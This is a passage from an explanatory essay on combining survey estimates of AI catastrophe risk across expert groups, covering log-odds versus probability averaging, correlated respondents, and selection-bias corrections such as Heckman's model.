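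| A sceptic's (−2.7, −1.0, 0) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| A worried person's (0, +0.5, +1.5) | 7.3% | 14.2% | 3.6% |

The worried person uses +0.5 on the assumption that people who fear AI tend to avoid careers in building it. No survey rules out any of these rows, though their answers differ twentyfold, from 0.7% to 14%. The weights matter most when a reader makes no corrections, because the groups are then furthest apart. With the first set of corrections, different weights only double the answer, whereas different corrections with equal weights change it sixfold. Which group to trust more may therefore matter less than which corrections to make.

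The method of averaging matters too. With no corrections and equal weights, averaging the log-odds gives 3.9%, but averaging the probabilities gives 10.1%. Most of the 10.1% comes from alignment researchers' estimate of 25%. If superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 0.38%, the average of the probabilities would hardly change, but the log-odds average would fall to 1.2%, because the drop from 0.38% to 0.01% is larger in log-odds than the rise from 5% to 25%.

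Each method suits a different explanation of why the groups disagree. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one group is right and each group's weight is the chance that it is the right one. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 25% then adds 8 percentage points to the average, whatever the other groups' estimates are. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if every group is measuring the same thing with some error, and the errors are about as likely to halve the odds as to double them. It also has the advantage that if new evidence doubles all three groups' odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas with averaged probabilities they would rise only 1.8-fold.

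Both methods assume that the groups are interpreting much the same evidence. If the groups had separate evidence and agreed, the combined estimate should go beyond any of their figures. Suppose two groups both start at 1%, do unrelated research and arrive at 5%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.2, and together the two findings justify an estimate of 21%. If they had read the same papers, the combined estimate would still be 5%.

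The groups in this dispute overlap in their members and in what they have read. Some alignment researchers publish at the conferences that AI Impacts surveyed, many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had ties to effective altruism, and the forecasters read arguments that alignment researchers wrote. Counting overlapping groups separately can change the combined estimate a lot. Adding Bensinger's 30%, Carlier and colleagues' 10% and the summit's 25% as three separate groups beside AI researchers and superforecasters raises the equally weighted log-odds average from 3.9% to 7.4%. Averaging the three alignment surveys into one group first gives 3.6%.

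A large sample doesn't solve this problem. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 59 people from the summit are worth 4.7, and the 2,704 AI researchers who answered the question about long-run outcomes are worth 5.0. Weighting the groups by the number of answers would give AI researchers 46 times the weight for almost no extra information.

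### Corrections that need missing data

The corrections in the example are guesses, but statisticians have methods for estimating them. The simplest is to weight each answer by one over that person's chance of appearing in the sample. Suppose a field has 100 members who are very worried about AI and 50 who are not. If one in 100 worried people joins the field and one in 2,000 others does, the members represent 10,000 worried people and 100,000 others. Worried people then make up 67% of the field and 9% of the population it came from.

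AI Impacts could already partly correct for response bias, because it knows some facts about the people who didn't answer, such as how often others cite them. But that corrects only for differences that go with citations, and highly cited researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else. To correct for the entry filter, someone would need to know what people thought before they had a chance to join, and how many with each opinion went on to do so. Nobody seems to have collected this data. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the less worried people join at a rate of one in 1,000, the worried share of the population is 17%, not 9%. And if people below some threshold never join, weighting can't account for them.

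The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases in which opinion, or something related to it, affects who joins. Economists wanted to know what wages women could earn, but saw wages only for women who had taken jobs. Heckman's model has one equation for who takes part and another for the outcome. Applied to a field's opinions, the first equation uses traits such as age, degree and country to give each person a score z, so that her chance of joining is Φ(z). Among people with that score who did join,

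average opinion = average among all such people + ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, σ is the spread of opinion among similar people, and ρ is the correlation between their opinions and whatever else draws them to the field.

The last term is largest for people who looked least likely to join. With a spread of 1.5 and a correlation ρ of 0.6, estimates are too high by 2.4 in log-odds for members whose traits gave them a 1% chance of joining, and by 1.3 for those with a 20% chance. A classics graduate probably needed stronger convictions to go into alignment research than a machine-learning graduate did. If the unlikely recruits are more worried than the likely ones by more than their backgrounds explain, we can use the excess to estimate ρ, and so the effect of the whole filter.

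To use this correction, researchers would need to know the traits of people who could have joined the field but didn't, as well as those of members. They would also need something that makes people more likely to join without affecting what they believe about AI. Otherwise the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve, including in the thin tail that the field's members come from. Salary might work, but living near an alignment organisation wouldn't, because its neighbours also hear its arguments. If an employer offered higher pay to randomly chosen applicants and recorded every applicant's estimate of the risk before making the offers, researchers could compare people who joined for ordinary pay with people who joined only because of the higher pay. They could also check the corrected figure against the estimates of applicants who turned the job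 down.
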